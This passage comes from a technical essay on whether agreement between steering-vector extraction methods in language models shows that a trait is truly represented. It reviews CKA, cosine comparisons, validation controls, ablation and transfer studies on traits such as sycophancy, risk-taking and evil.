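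| Trait | Model | Cosine | Squared | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Llama | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Formality | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | Llama | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Politeness | Qwen | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | Llama | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | −0.32 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
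| Agreeableness | Llama | −0.33 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

No pair comes close to 0.7. Sentiment in Llama has the highest squared cosine, but its two vectors point in roughly opposite directions, so a researcher who ranked the pairs by CKA would put the pair that disagrees most at the top. Low cosines are expected for a component that ignores the trait labels. The last column is more surprising, because vectors that are nearly perpendicular, or even opposed, seem to have almost the same effect on the trait.

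The paper explains this with a short piece of linear algebra. Let $o$ be the list of scores, called logits, that the model gives to every possible next token. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each of these scores changes with each number in the activation. For gentle steering,

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

If $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ change the logits in the same way. The vectors $v_0$ that satisfy this equation make up the null space of $J$, which has $d-\mathrm{rank}(J)$ dimensions. When the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$, and no test of the model's output can determine which one is the trait vector. More prompts don't help if the same directions leave the logits unchanged on all of them.

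The algebra is sound, but how much it matters depends on the size of the null space. The vocabulary is much larger than $d$, so $J$ could have full rank $d$. The paper argues that the effective rank is low in practice because activations vary noticeably in only a few directions over 200 prompts, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. But 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 directions, so this method would find at least 90% of the dimensions empty in any model of either width. It also measures where the activations vary, whereas the null space contains the directions that don't affect the model's output. The paper acknowledges that it has not verified that the two coincide.

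The paper's own measurements suggest that most directions are not in the null space. The researchers added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each trait vector, and this moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the trait vector itself had. If most directions were in the null space, the addition would hardly have moved the logits.

The paper stresses a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing the trait vector with a random one. But replacement removes the trait vector's effect as well as adding a new one, so it should cause a larger change whether or not there is a null space. For formality in Llama, the trait vector changed the logits by 119 and the perpendicular vector by 64. If those two changes are at right angles, Pythagoras predicts a change of $\sqrt{119^2+64^2}\approx135$ for the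 replacement, and the measured change was 137.

A weaker version of the argument still holds despite this objection. Suppose the only evidence is a single trait score, such as a classifier's rating for formality. The Jacobian of one number has a single row, so its null space has at least $d-1$ dimensions for any model. To a first approximation, adding any vector from this space doesn't change the rating. A trait score therefore can't identify a unique direction, although the added vectors may change the text in ways the score doesn't measure.

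### Could both vectors simply have been weak?

Two vectors can have similar effects because both change the trait a lot or because neither does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* states that steering reliably shifts behaviour in the intended direction, and plots classifier scores against steering strength. But it gives no effect size for either vector relative to unsteered text, so a small $d$ between the vectors is hard to interpret.

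The sentiment vectors in Llama allow an indirect check. Suppose that they have equal length and that their effects add up. The principal component $v_2$ is then a mixture of the difference of means $v_1$ and a perpendicular vector $u$ of the same length:

$$v_2=-0.54\,v_1+0.84\,u$$

If $v_1$ raises the sentiment score by $E$ and $u$ raises it by $U$, then $v_2$ raises it by $-0.54E+0.84U$. This equals $E$ only if $U$ is about $1.8E$, so the part of the principal component orthogonal to the difference of means would have to be nearly twice as effective as the difference of means itself. If $u$ instead has no effect on sentiment, the gap between the two vectors is $1.54E$. A $d$ of 0.19 then implies that $E$ is about 0.12 standard deviations, which is negligible by the paper's standard. The calculation can't rule out the first possibility, but it requires $U$ and $E$ to happen to have this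 ratio, and the second doesn't.

Sampling error could also hide real differences. With about 100 test prompts per vector, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.14 if we treat the two sets of outputs as independent. A measured value of 0.19 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5.

The paper's main test of equivalence has a different weakness. It compares $v$ with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector. Both contain all of $v$, so similar results don't show that a different direction can have the same effect. In one version of the test, which used prompts like those used for extraction, the results differed, with $d$ about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits. But $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make $d$ smaller for a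 given difference.

The study is therefore good evidence that a difference of means and a principal component can point in very different directions, but much weaker evidence that vectors that differ this much can steer a trait equally well.

### Three kinds of text for one trait

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence. They extracted vectors for the evil trait in OLMo-3-7B from character descriptions, dialogues and narrated stories. The vectors from all three sources made the model more evil, by similar amounts on average. Yet the cosines between them were all below 0.5, so their squares are below 0.25. Each vector was a difference of means, so the disagreement comes from the texts.

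Changing the judge made much less difference than changing the kind of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. For the same kind of text, the evil vectors from the two judges had cosines of 0.99 for descriptions, 0.98 for narration and 0.93 for dialogue. The cosine between one judge's description vector and the other's dialogue vector was 0.47. A researcher who treated the two judges as two methods would therefore report a squared cosine of at least 0.86, while one who compared descriptions with dialogues would report about 0.22 for the same trait in the same model.

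A cosine of 0.47 is well above chance, since two unrelated vectors in a space with 50 effective dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.14. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and all these parts are mutually perpendicular, then about 47% of the squared length is shared. That is enough to explain why all three vectors steer. The squared score of 0.22 makes the overlap look smaller.

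The differences between the vectors also affect behaviour. The researchers sorted the steered texts using a psychological scheme with four roots of evil. Instrumental evil, where harm is a means to some other end, was the most common with every vector. The description vector produced more evil in response to wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. The description vector also made the writing less coherent, with an average score of 56 out of 100, compared with about 71 for the other two.

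In a second model, Apertus-8B, the cosines were again below 0.5. In each test format, the vector extracted from text in that format had the largest effect of the three. The average effect was 21.9 points when the extraction and test formats matched and 13.6 when they didn't, a difference that a single average over formats would not show.

Angle is an even poorer guide to effect when the vectors come from different stages of training. The first usable vectors in OLMo-3 appeared after 0.22% of pretraining and had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, or about 0.09 when squared. These early vectors could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model. Later vectors generally steered it more strongly, so the change in direction mattered, but nobody could have predicted from the squared cosine alone that the early vectors would work at all.

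### Nine methods for risk-taking

The widest comparison is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, which tested nine extraction methods in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also distinguished a trait vector's possible effects on what the model does from those on what the model reports about itself.

Two gambling tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are losing cards and decides how many to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it decides how many times to pump a balloon that will burst at an unknown point. The researchers used the probability of every possible answer to compute the log-odds that the model would choose more than half of the maximum. For self-report, they used the BFI-44, a general personality questionnaire with no mention of risk, and DOSPERT, in which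 respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things.

They steered with each vector in both directions and compared the effects with those of eight random vectors. The table gives median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random-vector effects. They counted an effect as real only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average.

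| Source of the contrast | Methods | Effect on the tasks | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on BFI-44 |
| The model's own earlier choices | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions of people or on personality profiles passed this criterion in 31 of 40 tests on self-report and in none of 40 tests on behaviour. Steering with them made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them gamble more. The two methods based on the model's own choices passed all 16 tests on behaviour but barely changed the models' questionnaire answers. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern.

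The angles between the vectors show the same division. The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher between vectors that affect the same outcome than between those that affect different outcomes. The source of the contrast explained 60% of the variation in cosines, while the choice of model explained 0.6%. Behaviour vectors were nearly perpendicular to self-report vectors, and removing from each vector everything it shared with the other group left 92% to 102% of its effect.

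In this study, agreement between methods predicts which outcome a vector will change, but not whether that outcome is the one the researcher cares about. For example, the five methods based on descriptions and profiles had no detectable effect on the model's gambling. A researcher who used only those five could still mistake agreement for strong evidence of a risk-taking trait if their vectors agreed, because the methods draw on several theories of personality and one of them, the persona-vector pipeline, has its own formula and token positions.

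These five overlap, and their effect on self-report depends on that overlap. Removing the directions of one other group of self-report vectors at a time left 72% of the effect for the descriptions and 76% for the personality profiles. Removing the directions of all the other groups together left only 7% and 33%, respectively.

Vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both outcomes, but much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so the vector may partly represent choosing a large number. When the researchers removed twelve directions for features such as quantities, task wording and answer format, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. However, the choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other gambling task, although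 a general taste for risk should have affected both tasks.

The researchers took activations for the task-based methods at the token where the model makes its decision, but for most of the description-based methods they took them over neutral text. Some of the separation between the two groups could therefore come from token position. The researchers argue that position can't explain all of it, because putting the same instructions and descriptions into the prompt, without any vector, gave a similar ordering of methods.

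A further experiment mixed a behaviour vector $B$ with a self-report vector $S$, either adding or subtracting the second:

$$v=(1-\beta)B\pm\beta S$$

Adding $S$ moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Subtracting it moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a researcher could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more. Behaviour and self-report were not completely independent, because moving them in opposite directions was harder when $B$ already had some effect on self-report.

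The mixtures also show that two vectors can both score above 0.7 against the same behaviour vector and still push the model's description of itself in opposite directions. If $B$ and $S$ are perpendicular and equal in length, which is close to what the study found, both mixtures at $\beta=0.3$ have a squared cosine with $B$ of $0.49/0.58\approx0.84$. At this setting, subtracting $S$ still moved self-report and behaviour in opposite directions in 66% of cases.

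### Does disagreement refute a representation?

Vectors can also be almost perpendicular and still change the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* extracted vectors for several traits of AI agents, including risk calibration and eagerness to use tools. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, which squares to 0.007. In steering experiments, however, the vectors mostly changed a single tendency, how ready the model was to act. This comparison is between traits rather than methods, but if two methods gave vectors like these for a single trait, a researcher judging by the angle would conclude that the methods had found unrelated things.

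Perpendicular vectors can steer the same behaviour equally well. Suppose the behaviour increases at a rate $g\cdot v$ when we steer along a unit vector $v$, where $g$ is the direction in which it increases fastest. Five mutually perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with $g$, so each has 45% of the largest possible effect.

Later layers can also combine directions that are separate at the layer where steering is applied. In the risk-taking study, the two groups of vectors that changed behaviour had little in common. Removing one group's directions from the other group's vectors left about 92% of the effect. Removing them from the model's own activations, at every layer and token, left only 61% for task instructions and 40% for the model's own choices. The two groups may therefore rely on some of the same later computation. But this removal can also disrupt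 the model's ability to answer, so the extra loss may not come from a shared representation of risk.

Low agreement between two methods is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a trait. It does count against the narrower claim that the trait corresponds to one direction and both methods recover it. That claim is probably false for the three evil vectors. They all make the model more evil, but the texts produce lasting differences in the kind of evil.

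Before using disagreement even in this limited way, a researcher has to rule out noise. Two vectors from one method may differ because the contrast set is small, as Scherbakov and colleagues found with eight stories on each side. To see how much agreement is possible, the researcher can split each contrast set in half several times and extract a vector from each half. If the cosine is 0.95 between vectors from the same method but 0.47 between vectors from different methods, lack of data can't explain the gap.

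### Does agreement predict an effect?

The same geometry limits what high agreement can tell us. Let $v$ and $w$ be vectors of length one with cosine $c$, and let $a$ be the cosine between $v$ and $g$. The cosine between $w$ and $g$, which determines how well $w$ steers, must lie between

$$ca-\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ca+\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)}$$

If the squared cosine between the vectors is exactly 0.7 and $a$ is 0.3, the value for $w$ can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.77. So $w$ might have the opposite effect to $v$, or an effect two and a half times as large. Agreement at this level guarantees only that the effects have the same sign, and only if $a$ is above about 0.55.

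These are extreme cases. If the part of $w$ outside $v$ has no effect on the behaviour, the value for $w$ is $ca\approx0.25$, and $w$ works about 84% as well as $v$. That assumption isn't safe, because when Gao and colleagues split a steering vector, the part that closely resembled the original had almost none of the original's effect on the answer letters.

Agreement is more useful when we already know that one vector works. If the difference of means steers well in free text and a probe has a cosine of 0.99 with it, the probe will very likely steer well too. If we don't know whether either vector works, they could agree almost perfectly and both represent nothing, like the pair extracted from random labels in the previous section.

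Agreement between contrast pairs within a single extraction method predicts steering success more directly than agreement between methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun, reports that steering is more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs point in similar directions. To measure this, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, then computes the average cosine between these differences.

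A short calculation suggests why this works. Scale each of the $N$ pair differences to length one, and let $\bar c$ be the average cosine between two different pairs. The length of their mean is then

$$\sqrt{\bar c+\frac{1-\bar c}{N}}$$

which is also the average cosine between a single pair difference and the finished vector. With 100 pairs and $\bar c=0.1$, it is 0.33. The typical pair then differs in a direction about 71 degrees away from the vector that is meant to summarise them all. With $\bar c=0.5$, it is 0.71, or about 45 degrees. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so we would expect it to work more evenly when the same shift separates the two texts in most of the pairs.

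Consistent pairs also bring uncentred PCA close to the difference of means, as the previous section showed. Agreement between these two methods may therefore go together with successful steering because agreement and steering both depend on consistent data. Agreement would then be an indirect measure of consistency, which researchers can compute from the contrast set without a second method.

Neither measure shows which feature makes the pairs consistent. If the sycophantic option is always A, the shared letter also raises the average cosine. A multiple-choice test with the same arrangement would then count steering as successful even if the vector mainly made the model answer A. For sycophancy, steering on open-ended questions would be a fairer test because there is no letter to choose.

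## Which further tests would support the claim that the model has and uses the trait?

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Two tests can agree because both measure the trait, or because people tend to give the same kind of answer on any questionnaire. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test's scores always reflect its method as well as the trait. They therefore proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

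### Agreement on one trait has to exceed agreement between traits

Applied to trait vectors, Campbell and Fiske's four requirements are:

1. Two methods agree on the same trait, by enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This agreement is higher than the agreement between one method's vector for the trait and the other method's vector for a different trait.
3. It is also higher than the agreement between different traits within one method.
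4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods supply the vectors.

A threshold of 0.7 tests only the first requirement. Linear CKA with traits as rows comes closest to testing the fourth, but it gives one number for the whole set of traits. To fill in the matrix, a researcher must compare two vectors at a time, with prompts or hidden dimensions as rows.

Here is an invented example with two traits and two methods. The entries are CKA scores with prompts as rows.

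| | Sycophancy, difference of means | Risk-taking, difference of means | Sycophancy, probe | Risk-taking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, difference of means | 1 | | | |
| Risk-taking, difference of means | 0.78 | 1 | | |
| Sycophancy, probe | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1 | |
| Risk-taking, probe | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1 |

Both same-trait scores are 0.75, so both traits pass the threshold. But one method's sycophancy vector agrees with the other method's risk-taking vector at 0.72, so the scores meet the second requirement by only 0.03, a difference that another sample of prompts could reverse. They fail the third requirement because the vectors for the two traits agree at 0.78 within each method, which is higher than 0.75.

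We can also work out how little these vectors reveal about either trait. If all the correlations are positive, they are the square roots of the scores: 0.866 for the same trait, 0.849 for different traits across methods and 0.883 for different traits within a method. Scale each of the four sets of readings to a variance of 1, so that the total is 4. The share of variance that separates sycophancy from risk-taking in the same way under both methods is

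$$\frac{1+0.866-0.849-0.883}{4}\approx0.03$$

If all the signs in the same sum are plus, it gives the share that rises and falls together in all four sets, which is about 0.90. So most of what the vectors measure is common to both traits, perhaps how compliant the answer is.

A real matrix should contain signed correlations or cosines, because CKA discards the sign. Feng and colleagues found strongly negative cosines between vectors for opposing personality traits. Squaring these would produce high cross-trait scores and make the traits seem indistinguishable, even though the model separates them well.

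Overlap between traits is harder to handle, because some agreement across traits is legitimate. Evil and impoliteness, for example, probably go together. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could in practice hope only for "relative validity", meaning variance specific to a trait beyond what the methods share. A useful matrix would therefore include some traits that should be unrelated to sycophancy and one that should be close to it, such as politeness.

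These requirements are hard to meet even for psychologists' tests. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait never correlated above 0.16.

Noise can also make a matrix look worse than it is. Marsh et al. describe an extended version of the framework that uses latent correlations, which are estimates of what the correlations would be without measurement error. A rough equivalent for trait vectors is

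$$\frac{\cos(v_A,v_B)}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

where $\rho_A$ is the cosine between two vectors that method A extracts from separate samples of the same kind of text. If $\rho_A=0.5$ and $\rho_B=0.6$, an observed cosine of 0.45 becomes 0.82. The correction assumes that the noise in the two methods is independent, so it doesn't apply when both use the same texts.

Results can differ a lot between traits, and averaging over traits can hide this. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three such criteria to measures of personality facets, with 60 tests for each facet. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed all three criteria every time. Creative imagination passed one criterion in 33% of its tests and another in 18%.

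### Profiles can agree when the traits do not

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied the matrix to two methods of scoring text, using a dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts. One method counts words from emotion dictionaries, and the other uses a language model to pick out psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used each method's results to fill in questionnaires as if it had written the post, which gave 26 scores per post, including the Big Five and six kinds of risk-taking.

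The two methods barely agreed on individual traits. Across posts, their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06 and a maximum of 0.12, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. But when Harry and colleagues correlated the two methods' 26 scores within each post, the average was 0.71. The correlation exceeded 0.70, their threshold for high agreement, in 69.9% of posts.

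They explain the contrast by different calibration, with both methods capturing the same constructs on different scales. That can't be the whole explanation, because shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation. A simpler possibility is that all posts have much the same profile. Write each score as

$$x_{pi}=\mu_i+e_{pi}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score on trait $i$ and $e_{pi}$ is post $p$'s deviation from it. If both methods have the same averages but unrelated deviations, the profile correlation is about

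$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

This equals 0.71 when the averages vary about 2.4 times as much as the deviations. That is quite plausible, because some of the questionnaires run from 1 to 5 and another from −1 to 7, and Harry and colleagues' formula for profile agreement uses the scores from before they were standardised. GPT-4o may also give much the same answers for almost any post.

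An easy check is to pair each post's profile from one method with a random other post's profile from the other method. If the correlation stays near 0.7, the agreement gives no information about the individual posts. Standardising each trait first should also pull the average correlation towards 0.06. The scores do contain some signal, because five predictions about groups of posts held under both methods, such as more concern with security in a personal finance forum. But the same data would pass a 0.7 threshold for whole profiles and fall far below it for each trait separately.

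### Random labels and sham traits

Each of the remaining tests bears on one or more of the three claims: that the trait is readable, that the direction is specific to it, and that the model uses the direction. Random-label controls come first because they check whether the trait is readable. In the noise example, they gave an agreement of 0.95. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) plots such a baseline next to the accuracy of its sycophancy vectors at every layer.

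A sham trait keeps the confounds, which random labels remove along with every other consistent difference between the two classes. For instance, the researcher could write two sets of system prompts that both ask for candour but differ in length and wording, and run them through the full pipeline as if one set stood for a trait. If two methods agree at 0.80 on several sham traits, a score of 0.75 for sycophancy is no evidence that the vectors are specific to sycophancy.

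These controls should use real activations instead of random data. The blog post *The Imposters Among Us* compared thresholds from random data with thresholds from real vectors whose labels had been shuffled. In two tests the random-data threshold was about 150 times lower, and in another it was 100 times higher.

### Independent contrast sets

Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity at two ends of a scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar measurements and validity as agreement between very different ones. Comparing results from two halves of one contrast set tests reliability, and comparing two formulas on the same texts mostly does too. Comparing results from contrast sets that bring out the trait in different ways comes closer to testing validity, and agreement between those results supports the claim that the direction is specific to the trait.

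*The Imposters Among Us* shows that reliability can be misleading. The researchers used prompts with worked examples to extract function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B. These vectors make a model perform a task such as "name the month $k$ months later". Some prompts drew on all twelve months and others on only four or six. Vectors from separate halves of the restricted prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Adding the worst set of vectors to the model also tripled its accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26.

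But about 95% of the time, the restricted vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever $k$ was. Accuracy rose because a neighbouring month is correct when $k$ is 1 or 11. The restricted vectors were also slightly more stable than the good ones (0.99 against 0.98), so a researcher choosing between contrast sets by reliability would have picked the wrong one.

The blog post proposes naming the most likely alternative explanation and counting only the cases where it and the trait would produce different outputs. For sycophancy, one alternative is a general tendency to say yes. The two would produce different answers when a user says, "I don't think I was rude, was I?", because the flattering answer is no. The month experiment covers one small model and one family of tasks, but the check would take little work for any trait.

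### Predicting held-out behaviour

A vector supports the claim that a trait is readable only if it works on examples that were not used to extract it. Many such tests are easier than they look. Vennemeyer and colleagues took activations at the end of the model's response, as did *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. By then the model has already agreed or disagreed with the user, so the vector only has to detect sycophancy in a finished text.

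A harder test is whether the vector can predict what the model will do on new kinds of questions, using only the activation before the response begins. The researcher should also test simple predictors, such as the model's confidence in its original answer. If adding the vector to these doesn't improve the prediction, the vector may only be measuring confidence or another simple property, rather than the trait.

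Even a successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people take different risks depending on whether a loss is final or still on paper. The paper reports that a Gemma model had a readable representation, but that steering with it did not control the model's behaviour. The paper tested only one layer and token position, and leaves open whether that explains the result.

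Steering can also work when the logit lens fails to find the right answer. The logit lens runs the model's output layer on activations from earlier layers to see which word they favour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens almost never found the right answer at any layer. A trained probe might still have found something, because the logit lens detects only the answer itself.

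### Steering, ablation and side effects

Interventions are the main evidence that a model uses a direction. Steering shows that the model responds when somebody adds the vector. Ablation removes the direction and asks whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. For a vector $v$ of length one,

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot v-m)\,v$$

where $m$ is the average value of $h\cdot v$ over ordinary texts. Setting $m$ to zero is simpler, but it may push the activation to a value that the model rarely meets. If ablation makes the model less sycophantic on prompts where it would normally give in, that is better evidence of use than steering, though the model could have a second route to the same behaviour.

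Both kinds of intervention need controls of the same size. Random vectors are the usual choice, but they may have little effect on models. Vectors for other traits, or vectors computed from shuffled labels, are a stricter comparison because they come from the same kind of activations.

Side effects matter because a damaged model can look like a steered one. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors often considerably reduce a model's general performance. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

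Vennemeyer and colleagues tested for a narrower kind of side effect. They separated sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and from sycophantic praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering with each vector changed the intended behaviour on held-out questions and left the other two nearly unchanged. They summarise this as a selectivity ratio:

$$s=\frac{\lvert\text{change in the target behaviour}\rvert}{\max(\epsilon,\ \lvert\text{largest change in another behaviour}\rvert)}$$

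The result is encouraging, but averaging this ratio over layers can be misleading. With the suggested $\epsilon$ of 0.01 percentage points, a layer that moves the target by 5 points and nothing else has a ratio of 500. One such layer among ten raises the average above 50 even if the other nine have a ratio of 1. The target and off-target changes are worth reporting separately.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a similar ratio for ablation where the correct features are known. It divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the others, and a ratio near 1 means the ablation did general damage. The paper also describes a mistake that CKA users could easily repeat. Its code matched directions by absolute cosine, so some matches pointed backwards, and the first steering test steered those in the wrong direction.

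Low similarity between vectors cannot replace these measurements. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* made its trait vectors exactly perpendicular and found almost no change in behaviour.

### Does one trait name cover one representation?

A vector might pass all of these tests in one setting and still not represent the trait in general. If it represents sycophancy in general, it should also work on other kinds of sycophancy and in other contexts. Such transfer supports the claim that the vector is specific to the trait. If steering also transfers, that shows the model responds to the same direction in those other cases.

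*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained probes on sycophancy about facts, sycophancy about opinions, and a mixture of the two. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that the probe scores a random sycophantic example higher than a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
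| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probes transfer well in Gemma but lose much of their accuracy in Llama. The mixed probe does well on both kinds in Llama, although the two kinds have different directions. A researcher who pooled the examples would get a vector with high held-out accuracy and might find that several methods agree on it, but couldn't tell from those results that the vector combines two things.

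The difference also affects how well steering works. With the mixed vector, steering could reduce Llama's sycophancy to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling too many answers. Using the two vectors separately lowered these minimums to 9% and 7%. The researchers balanced conversation length and controlled for topic and phrasing, but they acknowledge that subtle differences between the datasets may remain.

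Vennemeyer and colleagues found that how distinct sycophantic agreement is from genuine agreement depends on the layer. They extracted vectors from nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts and compared the main direction for each behaviour. Sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, about 0.6 at layer 20 and about 0.07 at layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Two extraction methods applied at layer 5 could therefore agree perfectly on a direction for "sycophantic agreement" when the model is only representing agreement in general.

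A direction for truth could also explain the later split, because sycophantic agreement in these datasets always repeats a false claim and genuine agreement always repeats a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked that the model knew the right answers, but they leave the relation to honesty open.

A model's representation of a trait can change with context even when the trait's definition stays fixed. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors again after prompting the model to adopt different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences accompanied differences in steering and probe performance. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when the model drifts from that role, which is when someone monitoring the model would most need the vector.

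*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It trained a vector for the assistant's preferences between tasks and applied it under six personas. Moving from negative to positive steering raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and the effect was strong under every persona. The paper mentions that the vector may instead track compliance with the persona prompt. This reading fits well with the results in open-ended conversation, where the same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

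Comparing vectors can't replace the transfer test. Nadaf extracted function vectors with eight different prompt templates per task and tested each vector on the other seven. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most about another 1% of the variation in transfer. A vector's steering performance on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

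### One vector that steers four tasks

All the steering tests depend on the assumption that a direction which reliably produces a behaviour stands for that behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges this assumption with two experiments. In the first, he trained a single vector $v$ by gradient descent to steer for four tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, at which the vector steers for that task alone. In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer for a task of their own, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

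If a direction stood for one concept and its length for the concept's intensity, the first result would be impossible. For gentle steering it is impossible anyway. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which the score for task $i$ rises fastest. To a first approximation, the change in that score is

$$\Delta s_i\approx\alpha\,g_i\cdot v$$

When the effect of steering is approximately linear in its strength $\alpha$, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the change for every task, so the task with the largest effect stays the same. That task can differ between strengths only if the steering is strong enough for the linear approximation to fail. Successful steering at one strength therefore doesn't show what the direction means at another.

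One reply is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a line that happens to pass through four useful places. Computing a difference of means involves no such search, so a coincidence of this kind seems much less likely. A difference of means also has a natural strength, because adding it with a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the trait exactly to the average activation with it.

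Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects it. He points out that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better than differences of means. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

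Nobody seems to have tested the reply directly, and the closest evidence is mixed. Vennemeyer and colleagues' sycophancy vectors are differences of means, and the target behaviour changed steadily in one direction as they increased the steering strength. But they scored only three behaviours, so they could have missed the appearance of an unrelated fourth. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that two traits can interfere destructively even when each responds to steering on its own. This is a failure of addition, though a milder one than a sum that produces an unrelated behaviour. The month vectors also came from observed activations, and they made the model perform the wrong task.

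A direct test, which would take fairly little compute, is to steer with difference-of-means vectors for twenty traits, one at a time and across a wide range of strengths, and score every output for all twenty traits. The test would then be repeated with sums of two vectors. If the intended trait shows the largest effect at every strength where the model stays coherent, that would strongly support the reply. Until then, vectors from observed activations are probably less exposed to Hewitt's problem than optimised ones, but the support for this is an argument about coincidence, not a measurement.

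### What to report with a CKA score

Anyone who publishes a CKA score between extraction methods should report:

- The layout, meaning what the rows and columns stand for, and whether the researcher scaled the vectors or fixed their signs first.
- The number of rows, and which traits or prompts they are.
- The number of columns and the participation ratio of each matrix.
- Whether the score is debiased, and with which estimator.
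- The chance level for matrices of this shape, from shuffled rows and from vectors extracted again with shuffled labels. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) does something similar for personality factors shared between models. It reports similarities of at least 0.92, next to the conventional cut-off of 0.85 and the 95th percentile for random data, which was 0.58.
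- The signed cosine between the two methods' vectors for each trait, if they come from the same layer, along with the cosine between repeated extractions by one method.
- The scores between different traits, within each method and across methods.
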